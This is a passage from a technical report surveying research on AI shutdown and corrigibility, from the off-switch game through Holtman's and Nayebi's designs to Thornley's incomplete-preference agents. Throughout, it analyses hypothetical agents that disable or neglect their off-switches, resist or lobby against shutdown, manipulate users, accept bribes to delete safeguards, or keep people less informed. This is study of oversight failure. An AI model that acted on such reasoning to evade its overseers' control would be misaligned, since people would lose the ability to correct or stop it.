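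The robot may also want the person to know about its faults. If the person would judge the action wrongly 30% of the time without an explanation and 10% of the time with one, the explanation raises the value of waiting from 3 to 5, by the calculation below. The robot would therefore give up to 2 units of utility to provide it. The agents in earlier sections had no such reason to reveal their faults, and one would have sacrificed utility to keep a fault secret.

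### People who make mistakes

All this depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot in the example carries out a good action with probability 0.6(1 − e) and a bad one with probability 0.4e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e. Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot bypasses the person once e exceeds 0.4.

When the stakes are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot waits only if its own chance of being wrong, p, is greater than the person's, e. At p = 0.02, for example, it doesn't wait for a person who errs 5% of the time.

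The rule changes when the stakes are unequal. If the bad outcome is worth −90 instead of −10, then at p = 0.02 acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 11.6e, so the robot now waits for anyone who errs less than about 15% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A number, β, measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 5, for example, the person errs about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but about 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. The robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In this model, the robot waits only if μ is close enough to zero, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived the exact condition:

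|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With β at 5 and σ at 10, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −10 and 10. If it learns more and σ falls to 2, it waits only if it expects the action to be worth between −0.4 and 0.4.

An agent is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain about what people want than the evidence warrants. Such a robot is more willing to wait for a person's decision but does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

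### Repeated questions

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, tested how much the result depends on a single round and free answers. ("CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.)

In the first version, the game runs for 100 rounds and there are two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. It would obey if the game had only one round, but it has 99 more in which it might find something better. It therefore drops the first action, stays on and proposes the second. The robot has learned from the person's instruction but has not obeyed it.

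Freedman and Gleave propose to fix this by letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the robot down. A rational person would say "wait" if some other action were worth trying, so if the person instead tells the robot to shut down, it can infer that no action is worth trying and again has no reason to stay on. The fix relies on the person correctly judging the robot's whole future, which is harder than judging one action.

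Asking also takes people's time. If each question reduces the payoff by 1, the robot in the original example still asks, because the answer is worth 4. At p = 0.02 the answer is worth only 0.2, so the robot acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be of little use, and they don't regard every action taken without asking as a failure. In the cases they examined, the disobedient robot usually paused or looked for more information, and was unlikely to carry out the action the person had just rejected.

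### Other ways to learn the answer

The switch is valuable in this game because it is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that if the robot has other sources, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

An original calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose asking the person reduces the payoff by 1, while reading the person's old messages reduces it by 0.5 and reveals U just as reliably. Asking is worth 5 and reading is worth 5.5, so the robot reads. It then has nothing more to learn from the switch, so it has no reason to replace the battery.

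So far the robot only neglects the switch, but it has a motive to disable the switch when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time and the messages are still fully reliable. If the robot reads the messages but leaves the switch working, the person will wrongly stop one good action in five, and the robot expects 4.8 − 0.5 = 4.3. With the switch disabled, it expects 5.5. So it would give up as much as 1.2 to disable the switch, and it would do so before reading the messages if the person might press the switch in the meantime.

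This table shows how the value of the switch falls as the robot learns, for stakes of +10 and −10. A negative number is the amount the robot would give up to get rid of the switch.

| Chance the action is bad, p | Value of the switch if the person never errs | Value if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

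Bypassing people is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong, but it benefits them when the robot's beliefs are accurate. With accurate beliefs and p = 0.01, acting at once gives 9.8 on average, while waiting for the error-prone person gives 9.4.

### A wrong model of what people want

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied robots of this kind in a series of small games. The robot knows the form of the person's reward but not the value of one parameter, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do, but the robot decides whether to comply. One path is always worth 1, and the other is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

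In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot believes that the second path is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers this path whether θ is 0 or 1. If the person tells it to take the other path or to shut down, it learns about θ from the instruction, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so the instruction has no value to it. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does.

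This robot is uncertain about what people want, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but it is uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure.

Carey then tried adding a routine that forces the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now direct a sound robot to the path worth 1 and shut down a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the routine operates if it can, because it assumes that people occasionally give random instructions, and one of those could shut it down there.

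Two ways of changing the robot's reward so that it accepts shutdown also fail. With a large reward for shutting down, even the sound robot shuts down, so nobody gains anything. With a simple form of utility indifference, the robot stays where people can stop it if avoiding the routine would lose it a little utility, but avoids the routine if that would gain it a little, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. Theorem 6 had the same consequence for the heavy machinery.

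Testing the robot's model doesn't always reveal the error. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot follow instructions for a trial period and keep deferring to people if its model predicts their instructions badly. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. People always ask for the good action, so the robot's predictions seem perfect. After the trial it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

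Carey concludes that the switch should depend on as little as possible. A small, verified module should watch for shutdown commands and override everything else, and the rest of the robot should have some slight reason to keep the module, even if the robot's prior and reward function are wrong. This is reasonable, since people mostly need an off-switch when another part of the design has failed. Carey thought such a system was feasible within the CIRL framework but did not build one.

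### The agent that has learned all it can

Researchers at MIRI have argued that this kind of agent will resist shutdown even without a programming error. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 blog post, explains their argument and reports an exchange about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game. (*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) takes its first word from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.)

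In the post's example, the agent believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. People are horrified and reach for the off-switch. If the agent lets them press it, they will make a world with plenty of their favourite colour but no paperclips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent values paperclips in the right colour at 10, paperclips in the wrong colour at 0, and the world people would make without it at 6. Two colours are equally likely. Making paperclips now is worth 5 on average, so the agent prefers to let people stop it. But it could also resist, find out the right colour, and then make the paperclips, which is worth 10. It was deferring only because it didn't know the colour, and it can learn that without shutting down. It can foresee this from the start, so it resists even the first attempt to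 stop it.

Russell replied that the example works only because the agent's prior gives every goal other than paperclips a probability of zero, which no designer should allow. If the agent learned a goal slightly different from the true one, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help. Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so an agent that thought people might object, for example because it was blocking a railway line, would ask first.

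Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops looking for evidence before it is certain, once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the effort, and then acts on whatever average it has reached. In his view, any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would leave that average far from what they want. A machine with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but it still wouldn't accept correction.

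According to the post, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that nothing can correct. Carey's faulty robot has such a model. In a comment accompanying *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one of the two authors gives an everyday example. If an agent is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream and that person pleads for chocolate, the agent may conclude that the person just doesn't want to admit to liking vanilla.

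Russell's reply is a good defence of uncertainty as a way to build a helpful agent. If the prior includes the truth and the agent reasons well, it will bypass people mainly when that is good for them. But the reply doesn't answer the objection as it applies to an off-switch, which people want in case the prior is wrong. The agent uses that same prior to estimate what the switch is worth and to decide whether to replace the battery.

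An agent that has learned everything about people's preferences could still value its off-switch if it expects to make mistakes that people would catch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to make human override less likely, but limits this claim to agents that see no corrective value in being overridden. The argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that is unsure of its goal, or one that is sure of its goal but expects to make errors in pursuing it.

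### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the person and the agent private observations, so they can see different parts of the situation. The agent then acts, switches itself off or waits, as before. They still share a payoff, and the person is still rational.

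In their main example, the agent writes code to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

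| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and stops the agent, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and lets it go ahead, so the overall average is 1. The person and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 1 on average, and modern code yields 2.5 because a person with version 1.0 stops the agent. The overall average is 1.75, the highest possible.

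The agent avoids deferring to a perfectly rational person because that person lacks information. In an original calculation, an agent that has legacy code and waits expects −0.5, because the person will stop it in the good case and let it continue in the bad one. It would give up as much as 1.5 to bypass the person. With modern code, the switch is worth 2.5 to the agent. Before it knows which code it will have, it values the switch at 1.25, so it has a reason to maintain the switch even though it will ignore it half the time.

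Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds if the person knows everything useful that the agent knows. There is then a best joint strategy in which the agent always waits. The same is true if the agent can tell the person everything it has seen. If instead the agent knows everything useful that the person knows, or the person can tell it everything, there is a best joint strategy in which the agent never waits.

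Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent waits with both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the agent runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues explain that when the agent asks about only one type of code, the person can infer the type from the fact that it asked.

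Some people won't draw that conclusion. If a person decides as though the agent's question revealed nothing, giving them more information can lower the payoff they share with the agent, so the agent may prefer to keep them less informed. This limits the earlier result about explaining faults, which assumed that an explanation leads to better decisions.

The agent's choices in this game are by definition the best ones for the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. If it doesn't, an agent that bypasses people to maximise the payoff may still do harm.

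### Several agents and one switch

An agent that would wait for people when it is the only agent may not wait when there are others. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes (β = 1).

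If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent slightly prefers waiting, which is worth 0.49, to launching, which is worth 0.48. When both campaigns are possible, waiting lets the manager run only the other one, which each agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore launches even if the second waits, because it expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. Once the first has launched, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first agent then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, whereas they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

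Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so agents that would wait alone also wait together. But a small departure from this condition can be enough to cause it. Suppose the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, and an agent with σ and β both at 1 expects its own action to be worth 0.4. Alone, it waits, because 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.5. If the other agent has already acted, its own action is worth 0.55, so it bypasses the manager. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the value of the agents' actions is roughly additive, which in the advertising example might mean giving each campaign its own budget.

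## Agents given the switch's upkeep as a goal

The agents described so far maintain their off-switches because of what they believe, either about whether someone will press the switch or about what people want. Designers can instead make upkeep part of the agent's goal, so that the agent maintains the switch whatever it believes. They then have to decide how much normal work the agent should give up for upkeep.

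Soares and colleagues noticed that their fourth desideratum, on obedient successors, conflicts with their fifth, on normal work, but they left this question open. Their footnote about "verifying and reverifying" rules out only the simplest answer, preserving the shutdown behaviour "at all costs".

### How many checks are enough

An original calculation shows when such an agent would stop checking. Suppose the chance that the switch will fail starts at 1%. Each check uses 1 unit of normal work and halves that chance, and the agent counts a failure as a loss of 1,000,000. After n checks, its expected loss is

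n + 10,000/2ⁿ

The nth check saves 10,000/2ⁿ, so it is worth making while that figure is above 1. The thirteenth check saves 1.22 and a fourteenth would save only 0.61, so the agent makes 13 checks. The chance of failure is then about 1.2 in a million.

The number of checks depends on how heavily the designers weight a failure and how quickly checking stops being useful. In the last column of this table, n checks reduce the chance of failure to 1%/(n + 1), so the first check halves the risk and each later check reduces it by less.

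| Weight on a failure | Checks if each halves the risk | Checks if later ones do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 | 99 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 23 | 3,161 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 33 | 99,999 |

If every check halves the risk, a thousandfold increase in the weight on the switch's upkeep adds only ten checks. If each check is less effective than the last, the same increase eventually multiplies the number of checks by about 32. The agent checks endlessly only if the weight is unlimited, which is what "at all costs" means. It then makes every check that lowers the risk at all and never gets back to work.

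These figures don't depend on how likely anyone is to press the button. Suppose instead that the agent lost 1,000,000 only when somebody pressed a broken switch. It would then make 7 checks if it acted as if the probability of a press were 0.02, and none if it acted as if the probability were 0.

Soares and colleagues also objected to adding penalties for blocking the button or for building agents without one. An agent that still has a reason to avoid shutdown will search for ways around the penalties, and they thought it a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection is weaker for an agent that doesn't care whether people press the button, which is the kind of agent Holtman started from.

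### The factory agent and its readiness term

In Holtman's car factory, petrol cars earn 2 each before the press and −2 after it, and electric cars always earn 1, so the agent lobbies for a later press. Holtman removes this motive with a compensating term, which the agent receives at the moment of the press:

f_c = V_N − V_S

V_N is the total reward the agent could still expect from its normal goal at that moment, and V_S is the total it could expect from its shutdown goal. Both start from the current state of the world, much like Bob's payment in the London example. The agent can calculate them even when it is certain that a press is coming, but the correction f(a₁) is undefined in that case.

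Holtman records each run as a string of symbols, with p for a step spent on petrol cars, e for electric cars, > for lobbying to delay the button press, and # for the press. "Lobbying power" is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press.

| Lobbying power | Without the compensating term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `ppppp>p>p>p>…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |
| 5 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp>…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |

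Without the term, the agent lobbies just before each deadline, and the switch is never pressed during the factory's 25 steps. With the term, it makes petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press, and then makes electric cars.

But this agent also stops preparing for the press. In one run, it can halt production to build a faster petrol line, and it does so at step 6, just before the press makes the new line useless. In another, the electric line will stop working at step 10 unless the agent prevents this at step 3, which would mean making one fewer car. The agent doesn't prevent it, so after the press it makes electric cars for three steps and then stands idle.

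Holtman therefore added a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. A second term enforces this by subtracting 10,000 from the reward at every step where an agent with the shutdown goal could expect a total of less than 5. The agent now saves the electric line, and its run is `ppSppp#eeee…`, where S is the preventive action. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that determines V_N, so its size doesn't depend on when people press the button, and it gives the agent no new reason to lobby.

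A calculation made for this report suggests that this agent would make the same number of checks however unlikely a press is. Holtman's simulations discount reward by a tenth at each step, and with that discount a permanent loss of readiness lowers the agent's total reward by 100,000. If the chance of such a loss is 1%, and each check uses 1 unit of reward and halves that chance, the agent makes nine checks.

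Above the threshold of 5, however, the agent is as careless as before. If a precaution would raise the value of a shutdown from 6 to 50, the agent skips it for one more petrol car. The threshold keeps the agent from spending everything on readiness, but it secures only the shutdown value that the designers thought to require.

Another gap concerns subagents. The agent can build a second petrol line run by a subagent, with or without a stop function, at the same cost. An agent with only the compensating term is indifferent between the two, while an agent with the readiness term builds the line that can stop. But if the second line makes only petrol engines, none of Holtman's agents has a reason to include a stop function, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. Holtman plausibly expects, but does not prove, that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can redirect, since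 they will be unsure what they will need later.

Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, without a readiness term. The agent then cared a little about what happened after the button was pressed, so it built the line that could stop, but it also began to lobby again.

### Guarding the goal and the button

An agent that can rewrite itself must also preserve the code that makes it obey. Holtman attributes part of the 2015 result to a model in which nothing in the world can change the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In the factory simulation, the reward function is part of the world. If a change to the code makes the agent serve the original shutdown goal less well after a press, the compensating term still subtracts the full V_S that the unchanged agent would have earned, so the agent ends up with less. Holtman proves that the agent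 therefore protects its shutdown goal as long as there is some chance of a press.

The agent will give up this protection if it is offered enough in return. Holtman simulated a "Bribal Cat" that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensating term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies against anyone pressing the off-switch. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent needs an offer of just over 5,000 cars to accept.

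Holtman warns against setting this penalty too high, for much the same reason as the footnote in *Corrigibility*. The agent would spend a lot of resources on elaborate defences against remote hazards such as giant meteorites. It would also be vulnerable to threats. If somebody demands two cars, worth 4 units of reward, for leaving the code alone, then by a simple calculation the agent will hand them over if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in 2,500.

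The two terms don't protect the button that people use. In one simulation, the agent could press or disable the button in a step that also produced some cars. It did so when that step produced 1% more cars than usual, but left the button alone when the step produced 1% fewer. Holtman therefore relies on physical design to make tampering reduce the agent's output.

One of Holtman's suggestions is to make the agent stop when people's side of the switch breaks down. A control centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that permits it to continue, and the agent treats a missing message as a press of the switch. In the earlier example of the button on the wall, a dead battery left the agent running with no way to stop it. Here, the agent stops if the control centre loses power, though it still has no reason to repair the centre.

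### What Holtman's proofs assume

The proofs show that, before the press, the agent acts exactly like one with the normal goal plus the readiness term, and that after the press it acts exactly like one with the shutdown goal. They rest on three assumptions:

1. The agent always chooses an action that leaves its reward function unchanged. This rules out irresistible bribes, as well as a creature that Holtman calls the Unstoppable Weasel, which chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does.
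2. A reward function gives the same result whichever agent is using it.
3. The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains.

Holtman found out why the third assumption matters by dropping it. The agent then builds a device that sabotages the production of electric cars if it detects the pure shutdown goal in the agent's core. The real agent never contains that goal, so the device never goes off. But the device lowers V_S, the amount the agent subtracts from its compensation, so the agent gains by building it and then lobbies for the switch to be pressed earlier. Holtman's improved version changes how the agent calculates V_N and V_S, and needs only a form of the first assumption.

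The proofs cover the first and fifth desiderata. For the second and third, Holtman relies on the button being physically protected and on a normal goal that doesn't itself depend on whether the button is pressed. The sixth also requires an environment in which the agent's efforts to stay ready can succeed. Holtman adds that a later paper describes an agent that meets all six desiderata and still does some lobbying for other reasons.

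### Obedience as a standard of behaviour

Carey and Everitt set a standard for the agent's behaviour without saying what goal should produce it. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, keeps people vigilant and is cautious. Under a cautious policy, stopping the agent never leaves people with an expected utility below 0, the neutral level.

Caution is needed because an agent without it could make itself so indispensable that even vigilant people would never ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy gives people an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, people ask the agent to stop and it does, so they do at least as well as if they always stopped it.

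A policy is *shutdown aligned* if the agent stops whenever continuing looks worse than stopping on the information people have, whether or not they ask it to stop. In the paper's main example, a person likes talking to a chatbot half the time. Continuing is worth 1 if they like it and −1 if they don't, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys the person without manipulating them gives them 1/2 on average. A second chatbot manipulates the person into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask, and also gives them 1/2 on average. This second chatbot is shutdown aligned but not instructable. If the person came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would give them −1.

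An aligned agent that can tell when to stop doesn't need a working button, so it could let the button decay and still count as aligned. An instructable agent has to keep the button working and within people's reach. A dead receiver would break the obedience condition, and the vigilance condition would fail whenever people needed the button and couldn't reach it.

Carey and Everitt point out that a utility-indifferent agent need not preserve equipment it uses only during shutdown. This would include a receiver that only listens for the shutdown command.

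Obedience with probability 1 is a demanding condition. The agent in the earlier example would not meet it even after its 13 checks, because its switch could still fail about once in a million times. Carey and Everitt defend the strictness by proving that a policy must be fully obedient and ensure vigilance if people are to rely on it under every change in their wishes that leaves them vigilant. That is a good reason to judge a finished design by this condition, but making it the agent's own goal would give failure unlimited weight and bring back the endless checking.

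### Five ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a design in which keeping the switch accessible is a separate goal that outranks normal work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five utilities:

- U₁, deference, is 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for a human's answer, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
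- U₂, switch access, is 0 if the agent's action leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, and falls below 0 by the size of any change.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, falls below 0 as the agent's action changes a range of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact.
- U₅ is the usefulness of the agent's normal work, and never goes above B or below −B.

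The agent maximises the sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. Three margins must also be positive, where c is the smallest penalty that U₄ can impose:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

Theorem 1 covers a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, with messages added. In this setting, every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then maximises U₅. The agent defers regardless of what it and the human each know, or how often the human makes mistakes, because it values waiting for its own sake.

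The weight of U₂ appears in none of the three margins because U₁ already makes the agent wait, and waiting never damages the switch in a single round. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a switch that wears out.

### Error bounds

A real agent would have to learn its utilities and plan imperfectly. Theorem 2 allows for both. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility in any situation, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The chance that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes side effects is at most

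(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)·(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

With invented weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1, B = 1 and c = 0.1, the margins are 58, 58 and 2. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 2.7%. Errors that small require very accurate learning, since total utility can range from −251 to 151. The paper's abstract refers to mean squared error, but the theorem depends on limiting the worst error, which is much harder to guarantee. If people are vigilant and shutdown is safe, the expected value of U₅ is no lower than −B times the bound on the chance of failure.

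Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, in which the agent can create others that copy its five utilities. Rewards in each later round count for less by a factor γ. The chance of any failure is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ))·C·(1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

C is the same sum of reciprocals as before, but with each margin reduced by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round, which is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The reduced margins must still be positive.

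That severely restricts γ, which by this report's own calculation must be below 1/9, because Δ₃ is never more than α₄ and the largest reward is always more than 4α₄. Nayebi's appendix puts the limit at 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the designers can't raise α₄ without also raising the three weights above it. With γ below 1/9, the last factor in the bound exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is larger.

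The theorem also includes a "control meter" that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever passes λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds (T = 10) and λ = 0.9, this bound is 96%. The guarantee of net benefit to people over several rounds is even weaker, because it requires every safe round to be worth the maximum, B. Theorem 3 shows that an agent that makes no errors would behave well, but it guarantees little about an agent that makes small errors over a long time.

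### Whether the ranking leads to endless checking

If U₂ rewarded the agent for a more reliable switch, the ranking would encourage the behaviour that the 2015 footnote describes. If that reward were weighted a million times as heavily as normal work, the agent would make the 13 checks calculated earlier, and under a strict ranking it would never stop checking. Nayebi avoids this by penalising any change in the switch's reliability, including an improvement.

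The two versions of the paper measure that change differently. In the 2025 version, the agent compared the switch after its action with the switch before it. When Nayebi presented *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* at a workshop in January 2026, the baseline was instead the state the switch would have reached if the agent had done nothing. Nayebi explained there that U₂ preserves people's ability to shut the agent down "rather than maximizing access".

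An original example applies both formulas to a switch that wears out. The switch now has a 99% chance of working, which will fall to 98% if nobody replaces its battery.

| Action | Chance the switch works afterwards | U₂, 2025 version | U₂, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 98% | −0.01 | 0 |
| Replace the battery | 99% | 0 | −0.01 |
| Overhaul the whole switch | 99.9% | −0.009 | −0.019 |

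Neither version of U₂ leads to excessive checking. The 2025 agent replaces the battery and then leaves the switch alone. The 2026 agent lets the battery run down, because repairing the switch counts as interfering with it. People could still replace the battery themselves, since the new baseline includes whatever they would do anyway. But if the switch is already broken, neither version gives the agent a reason to repair it.

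The agent's copies inherit its utilities, but a hacker might overwrite those utilities, and somebody would then have to check whether the altered agent was still safe. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs another program and does something forbidden only if that program finishes. A perfect safety checker could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

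The result concerns a single method that works for every agent, so people may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that checking becomes practical over a fixed number of steps. The test in the proof runs the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to protect private data, and passes the agent if its estimated violation rate is below one in four. An agent that disobeyed 1% of the time would almost always pass, even though the same result defines safety as having no violations.

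## Agents that ignore how likely shutdown is

Nayebi penalises an agent for changing the chance that its switch works. An agent that ignored the chance of shutdown would not need this penalty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training such agents, after proving three theorems about why it is hard to make an agent both useful and willing to be shut down.

### Three theorems about useful agents

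Theorems 1 and 2 of *Corrigibility* apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents, and their conditions are listed so that a designer can look for a condition that an agent could be built to violate.

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

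1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It plans by predicting what it will do at the next step.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.
4. It doesn't mind probability moving between outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
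6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that its preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available, and that its preferences are *complete*, which means that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference is easily broken, because an agent that is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X must also prefer Z to Y. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long period of operation, and always prefers more facts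 to fewer in periods of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short period with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

The Third Theorem concerns how much utility the agent will give up. It keeps the conditions of the Second Theorem and adds the condition that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of the press. Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up some utility now for a larger amount later, and to turn down the same amount now if taking it would lose enough later. It will give up that utility either to prevent a later press or to bring one about.

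For example, suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down at the second step and discovering nothing then. It will give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown and discover 101 at the second. If it were patient enough to trade 100 facts for the later 101, it would give up 100. Designers can make an agent less patient so that it will give up less to influence the button, but this also makes it less useful. The theorem doesn't show that the agent can influence the button by giving up only as much as it is willing to.

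Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, which would break the third condition of the First Theorem. But an agent might learn not to block the button and still build a decoy, or it might meet an opportunity large enough to outweigh its dislike. Thornley went on to work with the completeness condition instead.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a *preferential gap* between two options, meaning that it prefers neither and may still prefer neither after either one is improved, whereas an indifferent agent would prefer the improved one. John Wentworth argued that any agent that behaves as people want around its shutdown button must have such gaps.

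Wentworth's argument concerns revealed preferences, which can be inferred from what an agent will give up. Let A be good work with no press of the shutdown button, A− slightly worse work with no press, and B a press. The desired agent makes an effort to get A instead of A−, but gives up nothing to shift probability between either of them and B. No utility function can describe this, because A and A− would both need the same utility as B, while A would need more utility than A−. Thornley agreed, and had tried to make a similar point with the Second Theorem.

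Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down, and its length is the time that takes. An agent counts as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent trained this way always chooses five facts over four when the trajectories are the same length. If the lengths differ, it chooses at random, even between a short trajectory with no facts and a long one with a thousand.

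### From random choice to fixed weights

This seems to imply that the agent will decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent never completely rules out any length. Whether it resists or not, it might be shut down early or late, so it chooses between two lotteries that cover the same lengths. The argument about these lotteries has four steps:

1. Given three further conditions on how the agent treats lotteries, it has preferences only between lotteries that cover exactly the same lengths.
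2. A competent agent won't give anything up to move probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Someone who would take any flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig a draw for the flavour.
3. The agent therefore gives up nothing to make any length more likely. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*.
4. Suppose the agent also maximises expected utility among trajectories of each single length, and designers train it to treat certain gambles across lengths as equal, which puts the utilities on a common scale. With transitivity and a weak independence condition, it then ranks every lottery by adding up its expected utilities for the different lengths.

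Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the resulting rule, *Neutrality+*. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l, and each sum covers all possible lengths. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length.

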